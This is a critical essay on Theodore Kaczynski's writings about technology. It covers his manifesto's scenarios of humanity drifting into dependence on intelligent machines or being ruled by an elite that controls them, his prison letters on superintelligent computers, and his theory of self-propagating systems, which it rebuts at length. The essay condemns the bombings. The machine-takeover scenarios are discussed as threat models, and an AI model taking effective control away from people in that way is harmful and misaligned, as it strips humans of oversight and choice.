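# Kaczynski's later writings on technology: self-propagating systems, transhumanism and intelligent machines

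## What did the 1995 manifesto say about intelligent machines, and what did Kaczynski publish afterwards?

Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who gave up a post at Berkeley and moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he carried out sixteen bombings against scientists, business people and others whose work he hated. He killed Hugh Scrutton, a computer store owner, and Gilbert Murray, a timber-industry lobbyist, in California, and Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, in New Jersey. Balsamo and Whitehurst of the Associated Press count 23 people injured (*Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, has died in federal prison*, 2023), while the FBI counts 24 (*The Unabomber*, 2008).

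In June 1995 Kaczynski sent a 35,000-word essay to the New York Times and the Washington Post under the pen name "FC", and threatened to send another bomb "with intent to kill" unless one of them printed it. The Post published FC's *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) on 19 September, below an editors' note describing the threat. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh had recommended publication, hoping that a reader would recognise the author. The editors were reluctant, and agreement took three meetings, according to the Society of Former Special Agents of the FBI's *Teamwork in the UNABOMB Case*. After publication, Kaczynski's brother David recognised the author and came forward. Agents arrested Kaczynski on 3 April 1996, and he pleaded guilty in January 1998 and went to prison for life.

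The essay, which most people call the manifesto, has 232 numbered paragraphs, many of them about psychology, freedom and the political left. Only eight, paragraphs 171 to 178, discuss what would happen if industrial society survives and machines take over human work and decisions.

### The 1995 passage

Just before the machine scenarios in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski argues that nobody can be sure the survival of the industrial system would bring less suffering than its breakdown. He mocks the "technophiles" who expect science to end poverty and disease. In paragraph 171, he then grants, for the sake of argument, that industrial society survives the next several decades and its engineers work the bugs out, and he asks what kind of system it would be. He uses the machine scenarios to try to show that even his opponents' best case is a bad one.

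Paragraph 172 starts from the assumption that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. Organised systems of machines then do all the work, and people either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of them.

In paragraph 173, Kaczynski considers the case where the machines make the decisions. He declines to guess what they would do and claims only that humanity would be at their mercy. He spends most of the paragraph answering the objection that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all their power. He replies that humanity "might easily permit itself to drift" into dependence without anyone handing over power or the machines seizing it. As society grows more complex and machines more intelligent, people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running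 may be too complex for humans to make intelligently. At that stage the machines are in effective control, and people can't switch them off because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

Each decision to delegate to machines can be sensible by itself, and people can still end up in a position that none of them chose and none of them can leave. This doesn't require the machines to have hostile aims, or any aims at all, and there is no single moment when someone hands over power.

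In this passage, Kaczynski explains why people would delegate decisions, but not why they must delegate all of them or let their older ways of doing things lapse. A hospital that keeps enough staff who can work without its software can still turn the software off, with some disruption. The drift is irreversible only if such fallbacks are too costly or too slow for the people who would maintain them. That may well be true in many cases, but Kaczynski doesn't argue for it here and says only that the drift "might easily" happen.

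Paragraph 174 covers the case in which people keep control of the machines. Ordinary people run their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite runs the large systems. Kaczynski thinks this is already so in 1995, but he expects two changes. Better techniques will give the elite a firmer hold over everyone else, and the elite will no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, and this killing by humans is the only deliberate killing in the passage. A humane elite might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the rest die out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after them, with hobbies for all and "treatment" for anyone who is dissatisfied. He says that people in such a world would have the status of domestic animals.

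His contempt for rule by a soft-hearted elite depends on an earlier part of the manifesto, where he claims that people need what he calls the power process, which means having goals that take effort, reaching at least some of them and, for most people, doing so with some autonomy. He thinks a man who could have anything by wishing for it would end up bored, demoralised and perhaps clinically depressed. Readers who doubt this claim will find a benevolent elite much less terrible than he does, and some would presumably accept its rule.

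Paragraph 175 considers what happens if AI does not succeed. Machines still take over the simpler tasks, so a growing number of less able workers can't find work, which Kaczynski says was already happening. Those who keep their jobs need more and more training and have to be ever more reliable and docile, "like cells of a giant organism". Paragraph 176 combines the scenarios, suggesting that machines might do the important work while people shine one another's shoes, drive taxis and wait on tables. He calls this "thoroughly contemptible".

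In paragraph 177 he admits that he hasn't covered every possibility, but says he can think of no plausible one that is any better. His most confident forecast is in the same paragraph. If the system lasts another 40 to 100 years (until between 2035 and 2095), he considers it "overwhelmingly probable" that individuals will depend on large organisations more than ever, that engineering will have significantly shaped their bodies and minds, and that only managed remnants of wild nature will be left. This forecast doesn't mention intelligent machines. In paragraph 178 he says that technology is creating an environment radically unlike the ones to which natural selection adapted human beings. Either engineers will alter people to suit it or natural selection will, slowly and painfully, and he thinks the first is more likely.

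Kaczynski concludes in paragraph 179 that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences". This conclusion doesn't depend on AI arriving, and he includes paragraph 175 to keep readers from rejecting it on the grounds that AI may never be developed.

### How technologists came to read it

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects humans to merge with their machines, reprinted part of the passage in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". The book named Kaczynski as the author only on the next page. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had received a partial preprint from Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, and found this passage the most troubling part. Joy (2000) reprinted the same text in *Why the future doesn't need us*, in the April issue of Wired.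 He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. But he still "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

Kurzweil and Joy quoted only paragraphs 172 to 174. Their readers therefore did not see the opening, where Kaczynski supposes for the sake of argument that the system survives and works smoothly, the paragraph arguing that life would get worse even if AI failed, or the call to dump the system. Without these passages, the text reads like a free-standing warning about AI, which probably explains much of its later reputation.

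Joy's own fears were different. He worried about robots, engineered organisms and nanobots because they could copy themselves, and because small groups might use them without large facilities or rare materials. He also discussed the ideas with friends. One of them, Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about Kurzweil's merger of humans and robots. His answer would fail as a reply to paragraph 173, because the drift described there happens through gradual changes that people get used to.

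Some later accounts of the passage changed its "might" to "will". In July 2001, Slashdot's *A.I. and the Future* opened by saying Kaczynski predicted that humanity "will easily drift" into dependence on machines. The futurist Nikola Danaylov makes a similar change in *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?* (2025). He presents the sentences about drift as a warning that technological progress would lead to complete control by machines, and equates this with the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding. Danaylov condemns the killings as "monstrous and inexcusable" but thinks Kaczynski may also have been one of the first to foresee the dangers of AI.

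That claim is too strong. Kaczynski offered machine control as one of several possibilities, and only on the assumption that somebody builds the machines. He was not early, either. Danaylov mentions the writer Samuel Butler, who was attacking intelligent machines in 1863, and Kaczynski later credited Butler with foreshadowing the idea that technology develops outside human control. Musa al-Gharbi's *One Lesson To Learn From Ted Kaczynski* (2023) quotes the biographer Alston Chase, who thought people ignored the manifesto because its ideas were so familiar.

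The newsletter Pessimists Archive, which collects old alarms about new technology, used the same passage to argue the opposite just after Kaczynski's death. Its writer summarises the scenarios fairly and notes that they resemble current concerns about AI, but concludes that taking Kaczynski's views on AI seriously is dangerous. The writer points out that Kaczynski expected a growing surplus of workers, yet 28 years later more people were in work than ever before. That number rises with population, but it is still some evidence against paragraph 175. It isn't evidence against paragraphs 172 to 174, which are about machines that can do everything better than people. The writer also argues that over-regulation, driven by "the very AI doomerism Kaczynski amplifies", would make control by a small elite more likely. That might be right, but it doesn't depend on whether Kaczynski shared the worry.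 A reader commented that his ravings were "negligible evidence for or against the dangers of AI", which is a fair answer to Danaylov as well.

Researchers on extremism read Kaczynski for his influence. In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Jordyn Abrams calls him the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism and describes AI as its new focus.

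Publishers used Joy's article to sell Kaczynski's books. Feral House quotes Joy in the front matter of *Technological Slavery* (2010), but leaves out his sentence about murder and replaces "this single passage" with "Kaczynski's writing" in brackets, so that Joy seems to see merit in Kaczynski's writing as a whole. The altered quotation also appears in the distributor IPG's listing for a later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*, next to a line from the writer Dylan Evans recommending the book to anyone who wants to "stop AI before it's too late".

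### The later texts

Kaczynski wrote for the rest of his life in prison. The main texts on technology, with their later editions, are these:

- 2008: *The Road to Revolution*, from Éditions Xenia in Vevey, Switzerland, which printed 400 copies in English and also brought out a French edition.
- 2010: *Technological Slavery*, a revised and enlarged version of the 2008 book, from Feral House in the United States.
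- 21 July 2011: the essay Kaczynski (2011), *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, which opens by defining a "self-propagating system" as one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation.
- August 2016: *Anti-Tech Revolution: Why and How*, from Fitch & Madison, a date that comes from the distributor's listing, IPG's *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016).
- July 2019: a new edition of *Technological Slavery*, also from Fitch & Madison, according to IPG's *Technological Slavery* (2019).
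- 16 March 2020: the second edition of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, with updates and two new appendices, according to the bookseller's page, Spiralized Books' *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2020).
- 2022: a fourth edition of *Technological Slavery*, which al-Gharbi mentions.

Kaczynski died in a hospital on 10 June 2023, aged 81, after emergency responders had revived him at the federal prison medical centre in Butner, North Carolina. Al-Gharbi gives the date as 12 June, but a Bureau of Prisons spokesperson confirmed the death on the 10th. Kaczynski had late-stage cancer, and four people familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that he had killed himself (WHYY, *'Unabomber' Ted Kaczynski died by suicide in prison medical center*, 2023).

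Kaczynski (2008) opens the foreword to *The Road to Revolution*, the first of these books, by declaring himself "deeply dissatisfied" with it. He had wanted to write a systematic exposition but had produced "an unorganized collection of writings" that left out some ideas he considered important. He blamed a lack of time, as he was busy fighting a federal prosecutor's proposal to confiscate all his papers for the benefit of his "victims" (the quotation marks are his). He also feared that new prison rules would cut off his correspondence, so he published while he could. The complaint stayed in the 2010 edition, where he added that he disliked the new title.

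The book contains the manifesto, some essays, an interview and many letters. The longest item, at about ninety pages, is his correspondence with David Skrbina, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, Dearborn. Like the manifesto, the book advocates a revolution against the technological system. Kaczynski also used it to correct the text of the manifesto. He complained that earlier printings had dropped parts of sentences and even whole sentences, sometimes changing the meaning of a paragraph. He said his corrected version differs from the original manuscript only in trivial matters such as spelling and punctuation. He therefore had the chance to revise what he had written about intelligent machines in 1995, but did not.

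## What did his prison letters add about machines more intelligent than people?

Kaczynski said more about intelligent machines in his letters to David Skrbina, who began writing to him in 2003. Skrbina sent questions and objections, some of them from an unnamed colleague, and Kaczynski printed a selection of his replies in *Technological Slavery*. In the 1995 passage he had treated such machines only as a hypothesis. By April 2005 he considered it "highly probable" that machines would eventually surpass people in intelligence. He had also formed views on why nobody would stop the research and who would own the results.

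### Why nobody would stop the research

Skrbina sent Kaczynski Joy's Wired article, and Kaczynski responded on 29 August 2004. He found it useful on the hazards and thought that such a distinguished technologist's fear should help persuade others. He was otherwise unimpressed. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of ethical conduct and to blow the whistle when necessary, and he cited the Dalai Lama on love and compassion. Kaczynski dismissed this as "preaching" and said Joy understood human societies only "at a naive level".

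Kaczynski gives his own view of what drives the research later in the same letter. Skrbina had suggested that population growth pushes technology forward, and Kaczynski asked whether scientists would really stop developing supercomputers if the population began to fall. He wrote that scientists depend on money from governments and corporations, which fund research because they are competing with one another for power. If he is right, a scientist who refuses to take part changes little, because a rival organisation will pay someone else. Joy's code could still slow a field in which very few people have the necessary skills, but only if nearly all of them followed it.

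On 12 October 2004 Kaczynski made this part of a general theory of history, arguing that "objective" factors usually decide its broad course, rather than anyone's intentions. His example was the settlement of the Americas. Eastern Siberia had hunting bands, Alaska had good land and a land bridge connected them, so some band was bound to cross eventually, whatever any particular band decided. He added, in a qualification that also matters for technology, that if the crossing had been open for only 50 or 100 years, a single band's decision might have determined whether Columbus found anyone there.

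The same letter contains his first version of natural selection among human groups, which he later built into the theory of self-propagating systems. He says that groups, from two or three people to whole nations, survive and propagate best if they have the traits best suited to surviving and propagating. He admits this is a tautology but thinks it draws attention to things people overlook. He also notes that successful organisms replace unsuccessful ones, while human groups that are falling behind try to copy those that are ahead, so selection acts on social practices more than on groups of people. He thinks representative democracy spread this way, because Britain and the United States were rich and powerful and other countries wanted to be like them.

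Kaczynski can't use a tautology to predict which traits will win, so he needs a claim about the world. He makes one in March 2005, when he writes that systems which sacrifice power and efficiency for "human values" lose ground to systems that don't. This claim fits poorly with his account of democracy, in which the freer countries were also the stronger ones. He had suggested in November 2004 that modern democracy is really a form of discipline, which works only where people are orderly and obedient. That might reconcile the two, but it makes the claim very hard to test.

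He also gives a counterexample of his own. For centuries, he writes, a Western European nation that was ready and able to make war could gain power and territory. Now the rest of Western Europe would unite to defeat any member that attacked another. Being warlike has become a disadvantage there because people want to avoid war, so Kaczynski concludes that human will can be a "selective force".

He then limits the concession, arguing that Western Europe still has to be ready for war with outsiders and that peace at home makes it more formidable against them. He therefore treats Western Europe as the latest case of small political units joining into larger and militarily stronger ones, a process thousands of years old that doesn't depend on human intention. Human will seems important in Western Europe over a few decades, but he thinks it "appears insignificant" over the whole of history.

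But he allows that the same consensus could work if it covered the whole world, because there would be no outside competitor left to prepare for. He says this might not even require a world government. He thinks such a consensus would be very difficult to reach, because efforts since the League of Nations had made little progress outside Western Europe, and guerrilla war and terrorism would be hard to suppress in any case.

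Kaczynski doesn't apply this to computers, but it applies quite directly. Nations could agree to treat the building of superhuman machines as Western Europeans treat an invasion, which would make building them a disadvantage. This would probably be harder to enforce than a ban on war, because an army crossing a border is easier to see than a program in training, and anyone who cheated might gain an enormous amount. These are reasons to expect an agreement to be difficult, but he would need a stronger argument to show that it is impossible.

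### Who would own the machines

Skrbina's colleague was more hopeful, arguing that people restrict technology when it becomes necessary. His examples included the end of slavery and the control of pollution. On 17 March 2005 Kaczynski replied with seventeen numbered reasons why reform would fail, several of which bear on computers. He argued that the benefits of a new technology are direct and tempting, while the harms are often indirect and hard to trace. Once people have accepted a tempting but dangerous invention, he thought, only a breakdown of technological civilisation could reverse it. He added that people's standards also change, so that later generations accept what earlier ones would have found intolerable, and that in the meantime entertainment keeps people from worrying that computers may replace them "a few decades from now". These reasons partly explain why people might not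 preserve the ability to stop depending on machines, which he had left unexplained in 1995.

He calls nuclear weapons "perhaps the star exhibit" in the case against reform. He writes that superintelligent computers promise benefits that may seem to offset the danger, but nuclear weapons bring "only death and destruction", so they should be the easiest problem to solve. Yet after 60 years governments had made almost no progress towards eliminating them.

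The case is not as easy as he suggests. Governments keep nuclear weapons because they fear rivals who have them or want power over rivals who don't, so by his own theory these weapons should be among the hardest things to give up. The United States and Russia had also scrapped more than half of the world's peak stock of warheads by the time he wrote, so rivals can reduce a danger even if they don't remove it. A partial reduction might not be enough for machines more intelligent than people, because even one outside anyone's control might be too many.

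The letter's most original point concerns who will own the cleverest machines. Kaczynski presumes that it will be governments, corporations and other large organisations. A government's computers could then outwit its opponents "at every step". Armies and police forces might consist of robots, which would never change sides, unlike the soldiers in the French and Russian revolutions. He therefore argues that those who want to overthrow the technological system must not wait. In 1995 he had already described a small elite in control of the machines, but here he adds that it may eventually become impossible to remove that elite.

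This argument depends on the owners keeping control of their machines. A page later, though, he worries about computers supplanting human beings, presumably including the owners. Both could happen, one after the other, but he doesn't say how the first would lead to the second.

Kaczynski raises that second worry when he challenges the colleague to outline a plausible future in which everything turns out all right without a collapse. Among other things, the colleague must explain how he would prevent anyone from developing computers more intelligent than people or, failing that, keep such computers from supplanting people. These are good questions, and nobody has a fully convincing answer to either. But the lack of a plan in 2005 doesn't show that no plan can exist, and Kaczynski himself had sketched part of an answer to the question of prevention five months earlier, with his worldwide consensus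 against war.

The colleague also wanted the case for revolution proved "virtually beyond doubt". Kaczynski answered that going on as before could lead to human extinction or the replacement of people by intelligent machines, so even 90% certainty was more than he needed. It is reasonable to act against a catastrophe before being sure of it. But he also needed to estimate, just as carefully, what a collapse would do to the billions of people who depend on industrial farming and medicine, and he doesn't do so.

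### His forecast and Kurzweil's 2029

In a letter of 5 April 2005, Kaczynski explained why he expected machines more intelligent than people. He was "enough of a materialist" to believe that the human brain works solely according to the laws of physics and chemistry. He reasoned that the brain is therefore a kind of machine, that people should be able to build a copy of it, and that whatever they can copy "can certainly be improved upon".

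Anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on something non-physical will reject the first step. For everyone else the argument is fairly strong, but it shows only that such machines are possible, not when they will be built or that anyone will pay for them. The motive for building them has to come from his remarks about organisations competing for power. Developers have also taken a different route from the one he describes, training today's AI systems on huge amounts of text and other data without needing to duplicate a brain.

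Kaczynski guessed that computers would not catch up with people until "significantly later than 2029", the year he attributed to Kurzweil. He said he had no technical expertise and based the guess on experts' tendency to underestimate how long fundamental breakthroughs take. He cited a newspaper report that computer experts in 1970 had expected machines to surpass people within 15 years. He had been less careful in March, when he supported his warning about robot armies with a report that wrongly predicted that every household would have a robot doing chores by some time between 2011 and 2015.

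As of December 2026, his guess has three years left, and he never said what would count as catching up. Machines can already do a good deal of ordinary office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, fills in online forms, does web research, analyses scientific data and tests websites. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

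The best survey to set beside his guess is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It covers several milestones, and the dates differ widely:

| Milestone | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
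| AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 |

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put the chance of the broader milestone at 80%. If Kaczynski meant that milestone, "significantly later than 2029" looks right. But that milestone is very demanding, because a machine could be more intelligent than nearly everybody and still fall short in one profession. The dates for software may already be too late. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though perhaps not yet four times out of five.

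Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also pushed back their forecasts for artificial general intelligence during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026). Kaczynski deserves little credit or blame whichever way the forecasts move, because he didn't say when machines would surpass human intelligence or how to test whether they had.

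### Is disaster certain?

Kaczynski is much surer in the foreword to the book than in the letters, where he mostly writes about what is probable. In the foreword he says that one of two outcomes "will certainly result" from continued technological progress: physical disaster, such as an environmental catastrophe, or the reduction of the human race to "a degraded and servile condition". He thinks only the collapse of technological civilisation can prevent this. He admits that the collapse would also be a disaster, but believes it would be a smaller one the sooner it came.

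His reason is what he calls the principle of technological autonomy, which holds that people can decide what to do with a particular invention, but not how technology as a whole develops or what it does to society in the long run. He cites Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner to show that respectable people share his fears, including the fear that machines will replace human beings. None of them concluded that civilisation must collapse. Kaczynski thinks they were too timid to follow the argument through, but it seems more likely that they thought some control was possible.

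The philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) responds to a very similar claim in *The Unabomber's Ethics*. He uses the manifesto and the 2016 book but not *Technological Slavery*, partly because Kaczynski had complained about it. He takes Kaczynski to claim that people who don't return to pre-industrial life will either die out or end up in something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a comfortable society without freedom. Moen finds no argument for ruling out every other future. He adds that the claim is hard to reconcile with Kaczynski's own view that no society can predict its behaviour over a long period.

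Kaczynski could reply to the point about prediction that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A gambler who keeps betting against the house will almost certainly go broke, though nobody can predict the order of his wins and losses. Kaczynski would have to show that technology is similar, and in his later theory of self-propagating systems he tries to show this for physical disaster. Moen discusses the competition central to that theory only as a reason technology is hard to stop.

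Moen objects mainly to the ethics of Kaczynski's argument. He points out that Kaczynski gives technology almost no credit for its benefits, such as the doubling of average life expectancy since the late eighteenth century. In the manifesto, Kaczynski says that "primitive man" can accept disease stoically because it is nobody's fault, whereas modern people have their troubles imposed on them. Moen asks why modern people can't be stoical too. He thinks the whole case rests on standards that Kaczynski neither states nor defends.

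The letters that Moen left aside state Kaczynski's standards, at least in part. In November 2004 Kaczynski told Skrbina that the system might conceivably cure most mental disorders and clean up the environment, but would still leave the individual "powerless and dependent", like a well-kept dog. He would choose independence "no matter how hard". He also conceded that no answer to whether things are getting worse can be proved correct independently of a system of values. In January 2005 he conceded further that if he had grown up with plenty of freedom and too little food, he might well have traded some of the freedom for food. So Moen is wrong that the standards are hidden, but right that Kaczynski doesn't defend them. It is easy to be certain of disaster if being looked after by machines counts as one however well people live.

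Moen accepts more of the argument about competition. He agrees that technological progress is an arms race, and that groups have reasons to use new technologies before anyone can regulate them. He notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent defender of human enhancement, has similar fears about an arms race in AI. Bostrom proposes research on the risks, stronger institutions and international cooperation. Moen finds these far more promising than ending industrial society, by terrorism if necessary, but admits that it is hard to say whether they would work.

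Skrbina is much closer to Kaczynski, but he doesn't endorse the bombings. In his introduction to *Technological Slavery* he calls the tactics "deplorable". He sums up the case in five steps, from the claim that humans evolved for a low-tech life to the conclusion that the system must end. He says the logic is sound but readers may challenge any of the premises, and he allows that reform may be possible or revolution futile. Five years later he was less reserved. In *On the Question of Technological Slavery*, Skrbina (2015) calls the conclusion "straightforward and rational". He again calls the killings deplorable, but he also credits them with forcing the problem of technology on the public, and says people are appalled by Kaczynski "because he won".

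The logic is not as sound as Skrbina says. *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski's Technological Slavery*, a teaching outline, questions why a natural state should be a good one, since evolution favours reproduction and not happiness. Even if the system can't be reformed and will degrade people, the argument for ending it also has to show that ending it would be less bad than letting it continue. Skrbina's answer in 2015 was that the pain of ending it now would be "big, but survivable", but he doesn't say how he knows.

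## How does the theory of self-propagating systems work, and does it hold?

In his letters, Kaczynski had claimed that competition favours groups that put power ahead of human values. In a July 2011 essay, he developed this claim into a general argument that the technological system will destroy itself, whatever anyone intends. He expanded the essay into Chapter Two of *Anti-Tech Revolution* and made its claims slightly more modest. He opens the chapter by admitting that he is going "out on a limb" and that a rational reader might disagree. He also rejects Social Darwinism, the doctrine that the winners of economic competition are better people than the losers.

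Kaczynski defines a self-propagating system as one that can propagate itself by growing in size or power, or by giving rise to new systems that share some of its traits. Examples include wolf packs, beehives, nations, companies, churches and schools of thought. No one has to intend this propagation, just as bees don't intend to propagate their hive.

As in his 2004 letter, Kaczynski starts from the tautology that whatever is best suited to survive and propagate tends to do so, so his conclusions have to come from seven further propositions. He says he can't prove them, but he finds them intuitively plausible and consistent with how organisms and organisations behave. In plain words, they are:

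1. In any rich enough environment self-propagating systems arise, and selection gives them ever more complex and subtle ways of surviving.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that pursue short-term advantage with little or no regard for long-term consequences.
3. Systems that are parts of a larger system come to depend on it and on the conditions inside it.
4. Transport and communication limit the area over which a system can operate.
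5. For human groups this is the most important limit and the only consistent one, so some groups expand until they come close to it.
6. Now that transport and communication are fast everywhere, some groups span the whole Earth, and some systems would still do so if machines replaced people.
7. Most power then ends up with a fairly small number of these global systems.

The propositions about size fit some of history. The Persians held their empire together with a 1,600-mile road and relays of letter carriers. But the colonial empires broke up in the twentieth century, just as planes and telephones were making them easier to run. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Better communications don't reliably produce bigger states, though power may still be concentrated, since Kaczynski can point to superpowers and global companies.

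### The rival kingdoms

The second proposition matters most, and Kaczynski supports it with a story about several small kingdoms that share a forested region. Those that clear the most land grow more food, feed more people and field bigger armies. A kingdom that spares its trees for the sake of the future falls to its neighbours, so in time reckless kingdoms hold the whole region. The clearing that each kingdom needed to survive for a few decades then ruins the land, and they all collapse.

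Whether this happens depends on timing. The reckless kingdoms win if they can conquer the others before their own land fails. If the land fails first, the cautious kingdoms survive and can take over what is left. Kaczynski's tautology is consistent with both outcomes. He also assumes that caution is always a disadvantage in the short term, but a company that spends heavily on research may attract investors today because of what it expects to sell in ten years.

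His historical evidence is thin, as he partly admits. He thinks something like the story probably happened to the ancient Maya, but not as the sole cause of their collapse, and he says that "clean" examples are hard to find. In the 2011 essay he invented two savings-and-loan companies as an example because, he said, he didn't know enough economics to cite a real case. The book uses a real one, the financial crisis that began in 2007. Lenders that refused to deal in risky mortgages could lose business to lenders that accepted them, many of which later went bankrupt.

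This is a good example of short-term pressure, but the reckless firms did not prevail. JPMorgan Chase, which had been comparatively cautious, bought two failed rivals in 2008. Regulators then made banks hold more capital against losses. When a rule binds every competitor, being careful puts a firm at much less of a disadvantage.

People can also make such rules for themselves. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes villages that shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the common summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. These cases show that selection for short-term advantage doesn't always prevail, but not what would happen among great powers, because Ostrom's villagers could watch one another and faced no rival army.

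The third proposition, about dependence, helps explain why people would let their fallbacks lapse, which the 1995 passage had left open. A system that spends resources preparing for a breakdown loses ground to one that doesn't, as a hospital would if it alone paid for staff who can work without computers. This pressure is real, but governments can again weaken it by requiring every hospital to keep a backup.

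### From competition to collapse

Kaczynski argues that a small number of global systems hold most of the power and must compete for immediate advantage to survive. Because they have modern technology, their competition changes the climate, the oceans and the economy very quickly. All complex life depends on conditions that have stayed within certain limits for hundreds of millions of years, and large organisations also depend on much more recent economic arrangements. If conditions move far enough outside those limits, he argues, complex systems will die. He expects purely machine-based systems to die too, because they would also have developed under the old conditions.

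In the past, a kingdom that ruined its land fell more or less alone. Kaczynski thinks fast transport and communication have changed this. People who study industrial accidents say catastrophe is most likely when a system is highly complex, so that small disturbances have unpredictable effects, and tightly coupled, so that a failure in one part quickly spreads to the others. Kaczynski applies this to the world, which he says has long been complex and has now become tightly coupled.

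In 2011 Kaczynski called global disaster, sooner or later, "a near certainty". In the corresponding passage of the book he says only that a catastrophic breakdown "has to be expected", but later in the chapter he again treats the devastation of the biosphere as nearly certain. He presents the worst outcome, a planet too hostile for any complex life, as his personal opinion.

Tight coupling explains how trouble spreads but not how severe it becomes. The financial crisis and the Covid pandemic both spread worldwide within months, and nearly every government survived them. Kaczynski's theory requires a far greater shock, and he bases his prediction of one mainly on what he calls intuition about desperate competition.

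Having only a few competitors may even make restraint easier. Suppose an action brings one power a gain *g* but does damage *D*, shared equally among *N* equal powers. The power that acts comes out ahead if *g* is greater than *D/N*. With a thousand powers, it bears only a thousandth of the damage, so nearly any gain is worth taking, whereas with four it bears a quarter. Mancur Olson made a related argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), that small groups provide shared benefits more readily than large ones.

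Kaczynski could reply that great powers care about their position relative to one another, so the prospect of damage that hurts them all equally won't restrain any of them. I think much of the dispute depends on whether relative position is nearly all they care about. If so, his pessimism is justified, but if they also care how much they stand to lose, the concentration of power is partly good news.

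### Why he thinks peace would not last

One power might defeat all the others, or the great powers might agree to stop competing dangerously. Kaczynski doubts that they could agree, since they have failed to abolish war or nuclear weapons. He gives three reasons why the peace would fail even if they did.

He begins by noting that the world would still be complex and tightly coupled. Engineers can put barriers between the parts of a chemical plant, but he thinks doing this for the world would take a detailed global plan that nobody could carry out. Yet countries can loosen the coupling gradually. After the oil shock of 1973, for example, many oil-importing countries agreed to keep emergency stocks, which must now cover at least 90 days of net imports.

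He also expects allies to turn on one another once they have no common enemy. He quotes Benjamin Franklin's remark that a party splits as soon as it has "gained its general point", and in an appendix he adds examples from Rome, Mexico, the United States and the Anglo-American alliance of 1944. He considers this a tendency of self-propagating systems in general, so he thinks it would persist if intelligent machines replaced people.

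The American example doesn't help Kaczynski much. He describes how the states quarrelled after winning independence in 1783, but four years later they drafted a constitution that bound them more closely. Tokugawa Japan is a harder case for him because it was much like his forested region, but without the fighting. Its shoguns ended a long period of civil war in the early 1600s, faced little threat from abroad and kept the peace for about 250 years. Jared Diamond, whose *Collapse* (2005) Kaczynski cites on the Maya, describes how Japan also stopped the destruction of its forests in this period.

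Kaczynski also took a different view in his 2004 letter, where he suggested that a worldwide consensus against war might succeed because there would be no outside competitor. In 2011 he argued that the lack of an outside competitor breaks the peace, and he doesn't reconcile the two views.

Finally, Kaczynski expects new rivals to emerge inside any peaceful order and to become better at escaping notice or suppression. His examples include drug cartels, hackers, new companies, and the bureaucracies and armies that governments create and then fail to control. Such rivals do keep appearing, but police forces and courts adapt as well, and most criminal gangs never take over a country. He gives good reasons to think that a peaceful order would have to keep defending itself, but not that it would eventually lose.

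The record of treaties is mixed. In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski calls the agreement to phase out ozone-destroying gases "a clear success", but says it was possible only because the gases had little economic importance and substitutes existed. In 2023, governments finished destroying all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared under the 1993 convention, although Syria used such weapons after joining. Kaczynski could reply that major armies didn't need them much. Carbon dioxide is his best evidence, since emissions were still rising more than thirty years after the 1992 climate treaty. Governments seem to keep agreements when they lose little by giving something up and cheating is easy to detect. Powerful AI is probably closer to fossil fuels than to ozone-destroying gases in this respect.

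### Why do the cells of a body cooperate?

An animal seems to be a counterexample to the theory. Each of its millions of cells is a self-propagating system, yet except in cancer, they work together without any outside enemy to unite them. Perhaps people could organise the world equally well.

Kaczynski answers that evolution had to test animals repeatedly. A line of descent that reaches the *N*th generation has survived over a period of one generation, over two, and so on up to *N* − 1. Over hundreds of millions of years, these tests removed the lines whose cells competed destructively. Global systems can't go through the same process. There will be dozens or perhaps hundreds of them, rather than millions, which leaves few to select from. Each failure also disrupts the whole world, so after a few failures there may be nothing left to select from.

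This argument is the best part of Kaczynski's theory. It is hard to see how blind selection could produce a well-behaved world government if the first serious failure might leave no other system to replace it. But the argument also limits his claim about short-term advantage, because selection can favour the long term if some systems fail and others survive to replace them.

He leaves out another reason why cells cooperate. Nearly all the cells in an animal descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry discuss this in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), along with other cases in which separate units joined into larger wholes. Unrelated organisms can also combine in this way. The bacteria that became mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, came to reproduce only as part of their hosts, so their own reproduction depended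 on the hosts' survival.

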